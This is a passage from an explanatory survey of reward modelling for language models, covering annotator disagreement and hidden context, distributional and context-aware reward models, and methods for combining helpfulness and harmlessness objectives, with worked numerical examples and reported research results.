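Students gain from the information on average, but the reward model ranks it below the alternative. The gap between the two depends only on the 80–20 split, so it would be the same whether the information were worth 1 or 1,000 to low-income students. The average gain is positive only when the information is worth more than 4 to them. Surveying a more representative group of students would not change the ranking unless low-income students became the majority.

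*ResponseRank* (2025) argues that standard training can still pick up some strength of preference when people choose with random error. Suppose each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the values above. High-income students then choose the grant information 27% of the time and low-income students nearly always, which gives an overall rate of about 42%. The gap shrinks to −0.34, but the grant information still ranks lower.

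Comparisons with other answers can also convey how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an answer's Borda score is its percentile among all the candidates, averaged over contexts. Suppose there are six answers. Low-income students, who make up 20% of the total, rank the grant information first and a list of campus tours last, while high-income students rank the tours one place above the grant information. Relative to the tours, the grant information gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 place on average from low-income students and loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 places from high-income students, so it has the higher Borda score even though 80% of students prefer the tours. But because low-income students already rank the grant information first, making it more useful to them would not raise its score.

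Borda and expected utility agree when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's value. The noise is the difference between an answer's value in a given context and its average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings match if these differences are independent across answers and follow the same distribution, and if even a small advantage changes some choices. Ordinary slips of attention may roughly meet these conditions. The Pell Grant example fails the same-distribution condition, because the differences are −2.2 and +8.8 for the grant information and always 0 for the other content. The medicines question fails the independence condition, because kidney disease makes the long answer more valuable and the short one less valuable. The rankings can still agree when these conditions fail. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income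 students, its average value would be −0.4 and both rules would put it second.

Expected utility is not always a better rule than Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If an answer lowers utility by 1 for 99% of users and raises it by 100 for the remaining 1%, the average change is +0.01, so one person in a hundred outweighs everyone else. This seems right if the answer helps that person get money for college that they would otherwise miss, but not if they simply enjoy seeing other users insulted. Borda protects against such cases by favouring answers that are acceptable to many people. Halpern and colleagues report the criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

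### Why comparisons cannot recover the average

A developer who wants expected utility can't get it just by choosing a better algorithm for the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the town of Northam, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average value is +1. In Southam, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Half the people in each town choose B, so the comparisons are identical. Any algorithm that receives only these comparisons must produce the same ranking for both towns, which is wrong for at least one of them.

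Random error in people's choices doesn't remove the problem in general. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the proof to choice models in which the probability of choosing an answer varies smoothly with its reward. With at least two answers and two types of user, no method can learn how answers rank by average reward without information about the annotators.

Numerical ratings would be enough to learn expected utility if they measured value correctly. A reward model trained by least squares converges to the mean rating, because the mean minimizes average squared error, and that mean would be the expected utility. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected are data of this kind.

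More informative comparisons can also help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator can identify the mix of preferences in a population, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, and the time a person takes to choose also gives information about how strong their preference is.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study what pairwise comparisons reveal about correlations between the values people place on different answers, such as whether people who like one detailed answer also like another. They assume that these values follow a joint normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. If all answers have the same average value, people split 50–50 on every pair whatever the correlations, so pairwise comparisons can't reveal them. Asking people to pick the best of three answers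 reveals both the averages and the correlations, up to a choice of zero point and scale. This result doesn't cover the Pell Grant example, because with normally distributed values the majority in any pair prefers the answer with the higher average.

### Rewards as distributions

A reward model that cannot learn the average can still flag answers whose value seems to depend on hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed and tested two versions of distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a range of possible values, each with a probability.

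The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean m(A) and a standard deviation s(A), which together define a bell curve. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The categorical version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values. To predict a choice, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which A's value is higher than B's, and counts ties as half. In both versions, training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The spread is meant to represent hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

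The share of variation that the visible text explains is

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer)

If the means have a variance of 3 across answers and the average variance within an answer is 1, then r² is 0.75, and the remaining 25% of the variance is attributed to hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful and honest of two answers and others the less harmful one. The two groups' prompts differed so much that a reward model could infer which instruction applied. To hide the instruction, the researchers randomly chose half of the comparisons and had GPT-3.5 relabel them under the opposite one. When GPT-3.5 was given the same instruction as the human annotators, its choices matched theirs 63% of the time.

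The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on helpfulness judgements alone, 0.77 on harmlessness judgements alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower r² on the mixture showed that the mixed data was missing information. The two versions differed widely on the same data, which suggests that r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute measure.

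The researchers then gave each reward model 187 pairs of answers, one harmful and one safe. For DPL they scored answers in two ways: by the mean, and by a risk-averse score, the value that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary request was more helpful:

| Reward model | Training judgements | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
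|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer that gives the user what they asked for scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and its lowest values are very low. This explains why the risk-averse score helped. Both versions did worse than the standard model when scored by the mean, so learning a distribution wasn't enough by itself. The fall from 25.1% to 13.4% is about 22 pairs and is unlikely to be chance, but the fall to 20.3% is only nine pairs and could be chance. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how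 a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

Risk aversion suits this task because the worst case matters most when an answer may be harmful. It would not help low-income students in the Pell Grant example, because the grant information has a lowest value of −1 and the other content has a lowest value of 0, so the risk-averse score also ranks the grant information lower. The mean-and-variance version has the same problem even without risk aversion. If only 20% of students choose the grant information, the formula above can match that share only by giving the grant information the lower mean.

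### What has followed since 2023

The DPL experiment used a small model, Llama 2 7B, and partly artificial disagreement. Later researchers studied real disagreement and found weaknesses in the method.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and at least some had more than a slight preference. Standard reward models didn't reflect this disagreement well. Skywork, a strong reward model of the time, gave the answer it scored higher an average win probability of 84% where annotators agreed on a winner and 76% where most of them called a tie. Distributional models trained on every annotator's judgement were better at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the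 probability that a detector rates a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

However, the spread in a mean-and-variance model is hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale of either. In their tests, a mean-and-variance model performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

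To fix this, they add two coarse labels for each answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has a 90% chance of passing the low one and a 30% chance of passing the high one. Only one bell curve fits both figures, with a mean of about 0.42 and a standard deviation of about 1.11.

With these labels, models trained on one of the datasets reached 78.4% to 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, up from 73.2%. But the labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so part of the gain may reflect those models' existing ability to judge answers. The resulting spread also may not measure disagreement among people.

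A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent an answer that is worth −1 to most people and +10 to the rest. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) found that 24% of answers in one dataset had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The paper's reward model can produce distributions of any shape. It refines random noise step by step into a possible reward, as image generators do with pictures, and repeats this 32 times for each answer. The resulting distribution had more than one peak for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, so multiple peaks are only a rough sign of disagreement.

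For helpfulness, the distributions were closer to people's ratings than a single distribution used for all answers. For correctness, the result depended on the measure of distance. Wang and colleagues didn't compare them with a separate bell curve for each answer, so the results don't show how much the extra peaks contribute. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing between answers improved accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of their tests.

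Even an accurate distribution does not show why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined the reasons in a sample of disputed pairs, allowing more than one reason per pair. In 20 to 22% of pairs, the request was open to different interpretations, and knowing what the user meant could settle which answer was better. Length played a part in 38 to 44%, and preferences about length may depend on the reader's situation or simply on taste. In 14 to 24%, at least one answer contained an error that annotators had missed or weighed differently. Only some of these disagreements call for more context, and a wide distribution does not show which ones.

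## Does it help to tell the reward model the context?

A reward model may favour the wrong medicine answer if its input leaves out the patient's kidney disease, so an obvious remedy is to include it. Pitis and colleagues propose first settling the context, then scoring the answers within it. The context can be a criterion, a description of the situation or a profile of the user. Experiments show that adding context works well when it is short and bears directly on the question. Reward models make much poorer use of long profiles and lists of past choices. When nobody knows the context, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each possible context.

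### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues start from the user's intent, meaning everything that determines how good an answer would be for that user. For a given intent, each answer has a fixed value and choices between answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The user's prompt expresses the intent only in part, so the same prompt can come from many intents. A context z, such as "the patient has kidney disease", narrows down the possible intents. If only the prompt is known, an answer's value is its expected utility over the possible contexts for that prompt.

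Let g(z) be the true gap in value between two answers in context z, and p(z) the true probability of that context given the prompt. The reward model's estimates of these are h(z) and q(z). The true overall gap G and the estimated overall gap H are then

G = Σ p(z) · g(z)

H = Σ q(z) · h(z)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) · h(z) splits the error into two sums:

G − H = Σ p(z) · [g(z) − h(z)] + Σ [p(z) − q(z)] · h(z)

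The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|G − H| ≤ Σ p(z) · |g(z) − h(z)| + Σ |h(z)| · |p(z) − q(z)|

The first sum on the right is the error from misjudging the answers within a context. The second is the error from misjudging which context applies, and it is largest where the two answers differ most in value.

Suppose the short medicine answer is worth 1 more than the long one to a healthy reader and 6 less to a reader with kidney disease, and 20% of the people who ask have kidney disease. The true average gap is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so the long answer is better on average. A reward model estimates the gaps as 1.2 and −5 and the share with kidney disease as 10%. Its average gap is 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.58, which favours the short answer. Errors in the gaps account for 0.36 of the total error of 0.98, and the error in the share accounts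 for 0.62. The reward model picks the right answer in each context but the wrong one on average. The bound is exact here because the errors all push in the same direction. When they partly cancel, the true error is smaller than the bound.

The two errors trade off against each other. With no context, there is nothing to infer, so the inference error is zero and all the difficulty is in judging the answers from the prompt alone, as in standard reward modelling. If the context is "The preferred answer is the short one," judging the answers is trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as finding the right answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth between these extremes, and that a useful context settles many different comparisons at once.

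The bound doesn't guarantee that the two-step approach beats the standard one, because a detailed context may add more inference error than it removes. The bound also assumes that the reward is an average over contexts, but a standard reward model's ranking follows the Borda score instead of such an average.

### A dataset in which only the context decides

The approach needs reward models that respond to context. Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset to test whether models do this. Each of its 11,167 prompts has two answers and two contexts that favour opposite answers, which makes more than 20,000 items. A model that ignores the context can get only half of them right.

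One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers vitamin C, manganese and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s. Answer B covers sales, customer demand and supply chains. Each context comes in two forms:

| Form of context | Favours answer A | Favours answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The essay uses verified facts about nutrition and history | The essay considers the economic impact on the food industry |
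| Scenario | A student is writing a project for a nutrition class | A student is preparing for a business competition |

A scenario is harder to use than a criterion because the judge has to work out what the student needs.

Without context, the four models in the next table chose the right answer 50 to 52% of the time. The table shows how often they did so with context. Its last column comes from Multifaceted Bench, a separate set of 918 comparisons in which the context is a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts).

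| Model | RPR, criterion | RPR, scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same Mistral model, fine-tuned with RPR | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

For the last row, Pitis and colleagues trained the Mistral model further on about 34,000 comparisons, roughly 20,000 of them from RPR. The scores of 98.5% and 96.2% are on new prompts of the same kind as the training data, so the 11-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the model learned to use context in general.

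Some models barely changed their ratings when the context called for it. One context stated that the aim was to collect bad examples and that poor answers should get high ratings, so a model that followed this instruction would have reversed its usual preferences. On a set of comparisons called Preference Bench, the small version of Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the original preferences 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.3% without the instruction. Agreement fell to 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 29.3% for the fine-tuned model. But on votes from real chatbot users, the fine-tuned model's agreement was 51.8%, close to chance.

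On the same votes, the benefit of context depended heavily on finding the right one. The fine-tuned model predicted 77.2% of the votes correctly without context, and only 78.1% when given a criterion that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and both answers. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, but this is not a realistic target because a criterion written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it.

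### Inferring a profile from past choices

A profile describes a user once and can then serve as context for many prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the answers in the RPR test set as each of these users would. They then took up to 32 choices per user from separate prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile based on them, and gave it to the fine-tuned reward model:

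| Context given to the reward model | Agreement with the user's choices |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

Pitis and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 choices recover most of the benefit of the true profile. With 32 choices, the average gain was 85% of that from the true profile, though for one of the five users it was only about half.

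Real users would probably need to make more choices, because the same language model simulated these users and inferred their profiles. Real users are also less consistent. In the three-day test described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices. The rest of the RPR data is synthetic too. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, criteria and scenarios, and filtered out those it classed as unclear. The researchers checked 200 items without seeing the labels, and agreed with at least 95% of them. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can use a context that clearly determines which answer is better, which is easier than most real cases. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

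### Newer reward models and judges

Researchers have since tested reward models on longer and less direct kinds of context. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a test from 50 written principles for judging answers and found that existing reward models adapted poorly to principles they had not seen in training. Their own reward model takes the principle as part of its input, so a developer can change the principle without retraining.

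A realistic profile also contains much that is irrelevant to the question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave each simulated user about 200 value statements, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and four style preferences. The best of six reward models and AI judges chose the right answer 42% of the time without the profile and about 75% with it. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only items that GPT-4.1 got right under those conditions. The comparison still shows that irrelevant material makes the relevant part harder to use.

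Sometimes one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the instructions did not state which mattered more, the models chose the answer in the preferred style 33 percentage points more often on average. The models still favored style when the profile contained equal numbers of value and style statements, so the long list of values was not the only cause.

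*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used questions and past posts from 2,830 users. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Without any information about the user, the best model picked the answer that met the criteria 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. This is well above chance because personal criteria often overlap with generally good advice. Adding the user's past posts made general reward models less accurate. When another model first turned the posts into a list of criteria, accuracy returned to the earlier level and often exceeded it.

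With the user's true criteria, accuracy was 98 to 99%. In terms of the error bound, judging the answers within a known context added little error on this test, and most of the remaining error came from inferring the context. However, the judge in this condition was Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers from the same criteria, so other judges might be less accurate.

Past choices are even harder to use in raw form. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that receive a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in these comparisons, so that the user appeared to have the opposite preferences, about 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. Some should have, because certain answers are better for nearly everyone, but a model that inferred the user's preferences from the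 choices would surely have changed more of its predictions.

The models did use the examples, since including them raised accuracy during training from 48% to 97% on one dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as the topics a user had asked about. The result that 32 choices are enough to infer a profile is consistent with this, because GPT-4 Turbo had first turned those choices into a written description. Together with the results on personal criteria, these findings suggest that a reward model works better with an explicit statement of what the user wants than with examples from which it has to infer this.

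A clear and relevant context can also conflict with what a judge learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with changed definitions of an unsafe request. One definition classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral questions about sensitive topics as unsafe. On a set of 779 prompts and answers in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, when more than 15% should have changed. With the ordinary definition, they were no more accurate than with no definition at all, so they may have been applying their own standard all along.

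The judges could evidently apply the new definitions, because they followed them more than twice as well when Alloula and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. Context that supplied missing facts worked better than context that changed the standard. Short explanations of recent slang and events raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. In the medicines question, a note that the patient has kidney disease supplies a fact, while an instruction to prefer answers without warnings would change the standard, and a judge might well not follow it.

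Some context makes judgements worse. According to *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), earlier research found that persuasive cues, such as a statement that most people favour an answer, can lead AI judges to give wrong mathematical solutions higher scores. A judge therefore has to ignore some of the context it receives, which complicates training judges to follow context more closely.

### When the context stays unknown

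Many prompts leave the context open, and a single reward must then combine several contexts. Take the earlier values for the medicine answers. The short one is worth 1 more to a healthy reader and 6 less when the patient has kidney disease. The better answer depends on how much weight kidney disease gets:

| Weight on kidney disease | Average advantage of the short answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
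| 10% | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = +0.3 | Short |
| 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 | Long |

The result changes at a weight of one in seven (about 14%), and weights on either side of that could be reasonable. Perhaps 10% of all the chatbot's users care for someone with kidney disease, but 20% of those who ask this question do, because they have more reason to worry. To calculate expected utility, developers need the share among people who ask, which they can estimate from data. But data can't determine whether each context should count in proportion to its frequency. A developer might instead give patients at risk extra weight, or choose whichever answer does least harm in the worst case.

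The choice of rule matters too. With only two answers, the Borda score amounts to majority rule, which picks the short answer under both weightings because most readers are healthy. Pitis and colleagues see an advantage of their approach in letting developers choose the rule openly once they have separated the contexts. They also suggest that annotators' time may be better spent specifying contexts than ranking answers to ambiguous prompts, since there are probably fewer contexts than possible answers.

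Asking the user avoids the weighting but inconveniences them. If 20% of users have a patient with kidney disease, the best fixed answer is the long one, which carries a loss of 1 for each user whose patient doesn't have it, or 0.8 on average. A question such as "Does the patient have any kidney problems?" would avoid this loss if everyone answered correctly, so it is worth asking if the inconvenience is less than 0.8 per user. If only 1% had such a patient, the best fixed answer would be the short one, with an average loss of 0.06, and the question would hardly be worth asking.

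OpenAI's written rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, follow similar reasoning. Under these rules, the assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the trouble of asking. In most cases it should attempt an answer and mention what further information would help. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that answering at once may be best if the user can easily correct a mistake. This doesn't help a user who doesn't know that kidney disease matters and so never corrects the assistant.

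Users also lose patience with questions, so *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training assistants with simulated users who answer only a limited number of them. The assistant isn't told the limit. This training complicates the reward, because a question's value depends on how much the user's reply improves the final answer.

### Leaving the context out

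A model given no context still judges by some default, so a developer can't avoid these choices by leaving the context out. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five language models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

Some choices were about countries, such as which of two has the more interesting culture. Trhlik and colleagues ran 300 tests, each comparing one model's choices on one question in two settings, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share was also 37%, compared with 10% when they only reworded the prompt. Without a task, all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average across the settings.

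Other choices concerned 50 outcomes, such as receiving money or preventing a death. The overall order of preference was similar in every setting, but an average of 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

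In a separate experiment, nine models wrote texts in five settings, and Trhlik and colleagues ranked the models by how strongly their texts expressed various emotions and personality traits. They measured the agreement between settings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. The average was 0.66, which corresponds to an average correlation of just under 0.6 between any two settings. But the models differed so little that small changes could reorder them. The experiment also compared the models' writing, not their preferences.

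These experiments did not involve scoring answers, but reward models have defaults too. All six models in *EVALUESTEER* leaned towards answers with secular values when they had no profile, and most favoured longer answers. When the fine-tuned model of Pitis and colleagues received no context in the profile experiment, its choices matched those of one simulated user 78% of the time and those of another only 31% of the time.

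## How are several objectives merged into one number?

Even a reward model that has information about the father's kidney disease has to account for several qualities at once. The medicine answer should be accurate, warn of the dangers and be quick to read. Many developers therefore score each quality separately and then combine the scores into one number, a step known as scalarisation. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which a high score on one quality can make up for a very low score on another. Other methods limit this, but someone still has to choose their thresholds and priorities.

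### Weighted sums

An answer with scores r₁ to rₙ on n objectives gets the reward

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where the developer chooses the positive weights w₁ to wₙ. The weights act as exchange rates. If accuracy has a weight of 0.75 and readability a weight of 0.25, one point of accuracy always makes up for three points of readability, even in an answer that hardly anyone can read. The sum also assumes that the scores are on comparable scales.

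A weighted sum never ranks some answers first, whatever the weights, even when no other answer beats them on both objectives. Suppose three versions of the medicine answer score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for readability and completeness. With a weight of w on readability and 1 − w on completeness, their rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never comes first. A rule that ranked answers by the lower of their two scores would choose it.

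The weighted sum does not favor the balanced answer because it depends on average scores. A policy that gives each of the extreme answers half the time averages 0.5 on both objectives, compared with 0.4 for the balanced answer. But each user sees only one answer, which is either unreadable or badly incomplete. The total does not reflect this, which is one argument for keeping the scores separate as a vector.

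### Transformed sums

One remedy is to transform each score before adding it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose

u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ*)

where the sum runs over the objectives and rᵢ* is the score of a reference answer on objective i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(rᵢ − rᵢ*) is the probability that an annotator prefers the answer to the reference on that objective. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying these probabilities, so a high total requires the answer to do well on every objective, like a logical AND.

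Take two answers whose scores are already centred, meaning that the reference score has been subtracted:

| Centred scores | Plain sum | Probability of beating both references |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and −3 | 3 | 0.998 × 0.047 = 5% |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.731 × 0.731 = 53% |

The lopsided answer wins under the plain sum and loses clearly after the transformation.

The formula follows from the exact solution of the training objective. When β = 1, this solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^u, the probability that the answer beats all the references. The target distribution is therefore the one produced by sampling answers from the starting policy and keeping only those that annotators judge good on every objective.

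This interpretation assumes that, for a given answer, judgements on different objectives are independent. Suppose half the annotators are strict and reject an answer as both unhelpful and harmful, while the other half accept it on both counts. The formula gives it a 25% chance of passing both tests, but the true figure is 50%.

The transformation's effect also depends on the size of the scores. If the earlier scores of (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) are centred Bradley–Terry rewards, the extreme answer still scores slightly higher after the transformation, at 0.366 to 0.358. If all the scores were ten times as large, the balanced answer would score higher, at 0.96 to 0.50. The curve is nearly straight over short distances, so it protects against large failures much more than against small ones.

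The transformation also reduces the benefit of improving an answer that is already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success if a separate reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums at every level of the KL penalty they compared. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 answers, so part of the gain came from ranking answers better. The weighted sum often produced answers that scored much higher on one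 objective than on the other.

The reference scores act much like weights, which the method doesn't use. A low reference for helpfulness makes that objective easy to satisfy, so training concentrates on harmlessness. In the combined training run, the researchers set the helpfulness reference near the 75th percentile of the starting model's answers, after finding that the best weighted sum slightly favoured helpfulness. They note that these choices were probably not optimal.

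Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a different curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good, such as bread, that is extremely valuable to someone who has almost none and worth less and less as they get more. The version that worked best in their tests is

T(r) = ln(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

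T(r) = b · (r − τ) if r ≤ τ

Here τ is the threshold for a satisfactory score and b is the penalty factor below it. The best values were τ = 0 and b = 2. A third parameter controls how fast the curve flattens above the threshold, and one setting of it gives the logarithm.

The researchers transformed only the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. An answer with 6 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness then gets 6 − 6 = 0, while an answer with 1 for both gets 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69. Helpfulness can still make up for harm, but it has to be higher than it would without the transformation. With a helpfulness score of 10, the harmful answer would get 4 and again rank above the other.

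A larger Gemma model compared Google's Gemma 2B trained with this reward against the same model trained on a plain sum. For harmlessness, it preferred the model trained with this reward in 75% of comparisons that had a winner. Counting ties as half lowers that figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of the comparisons were ties. For helpfulness, both figures were 52%. Removing the extra penalty below the threshold made the model avoid answering, so it was much less helpful, whereas removing the logarithm changed little. The baseline gave both objectives equal weight, so a weighted sum that favored harmlessness might have achieved part of the gain.

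### A limit instead of a fixed weight

A developer may care less about how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth than about keeping harm below a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The training goal is then to

maximise average R(x, y), subject to average C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

where R is the helpfulness reward, C is the cost and d sets how strict the limit is.

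A limit needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry rewards lack. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators compare answers and also label each one safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model learns from both the comparisons and the labels, so that harmful answers get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

To enforce the limit, training uses an adjustable penalty λ:

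average R − λ · (average C + d)

The program alternates between improving the policy and updating λ. When average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for harm. When the policy meets the limit, λ falls, though never below zero, so helpfulness has more influence on training.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model, for three rounds with this method. From the second round on, they also collected new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators classed 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human and GPT-4 judges also rated the final model more helpful.

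The team compared the method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable penalty. In theory, if λ settles at some value, the resulting policy is also the best one for a fixed weight of that value. The adjustable penalty has the advantage that it adjusts the weight during training and finds this value automatically. A fixed weight between the tested ones might have done as well.

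Separating the objectives also helped annotators agree with one another. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. Separation also avoids mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels in a single reward model, where the instruction each annotator was given becomes hidden context.

The limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't rule out individual harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues first applied the constraint to every answer, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee safety for every possible answer.

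### Normalising rewards within a group

Scalarisation also depends on how the training algorithm uses the number. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm gives answer j the advantage

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

where R is the total reward and both statistics cover only that group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

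Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much better one answer is. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, their totals are 0 and 1. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases. Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward before adding:

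Aⱼ = Σ wₖ · (rₖⱼ − mean of rₖ) / standard deviation of rₖ

Here rₖⱼ is the score of answer j on objective k. A final step rescales the advantages across all prompts in a training batch, which keeps their differences in proportion.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the final step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

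GRPO also can't distinguish answers in the same group that reach the same total in different ways. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards on a continuous scale. GDPO often can distinguish them, but it gives rarer successes more weight, even if the developer considers the objectives equally important. Suppose four answers score (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) on two tests. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the only answer that passed the first test and 0.37 to each of the two that passed the second.

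Liu and colleagues compared the algorithms on tool calling, where a model must call the right function in the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the standard deviation also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the resulting model never learned the format.

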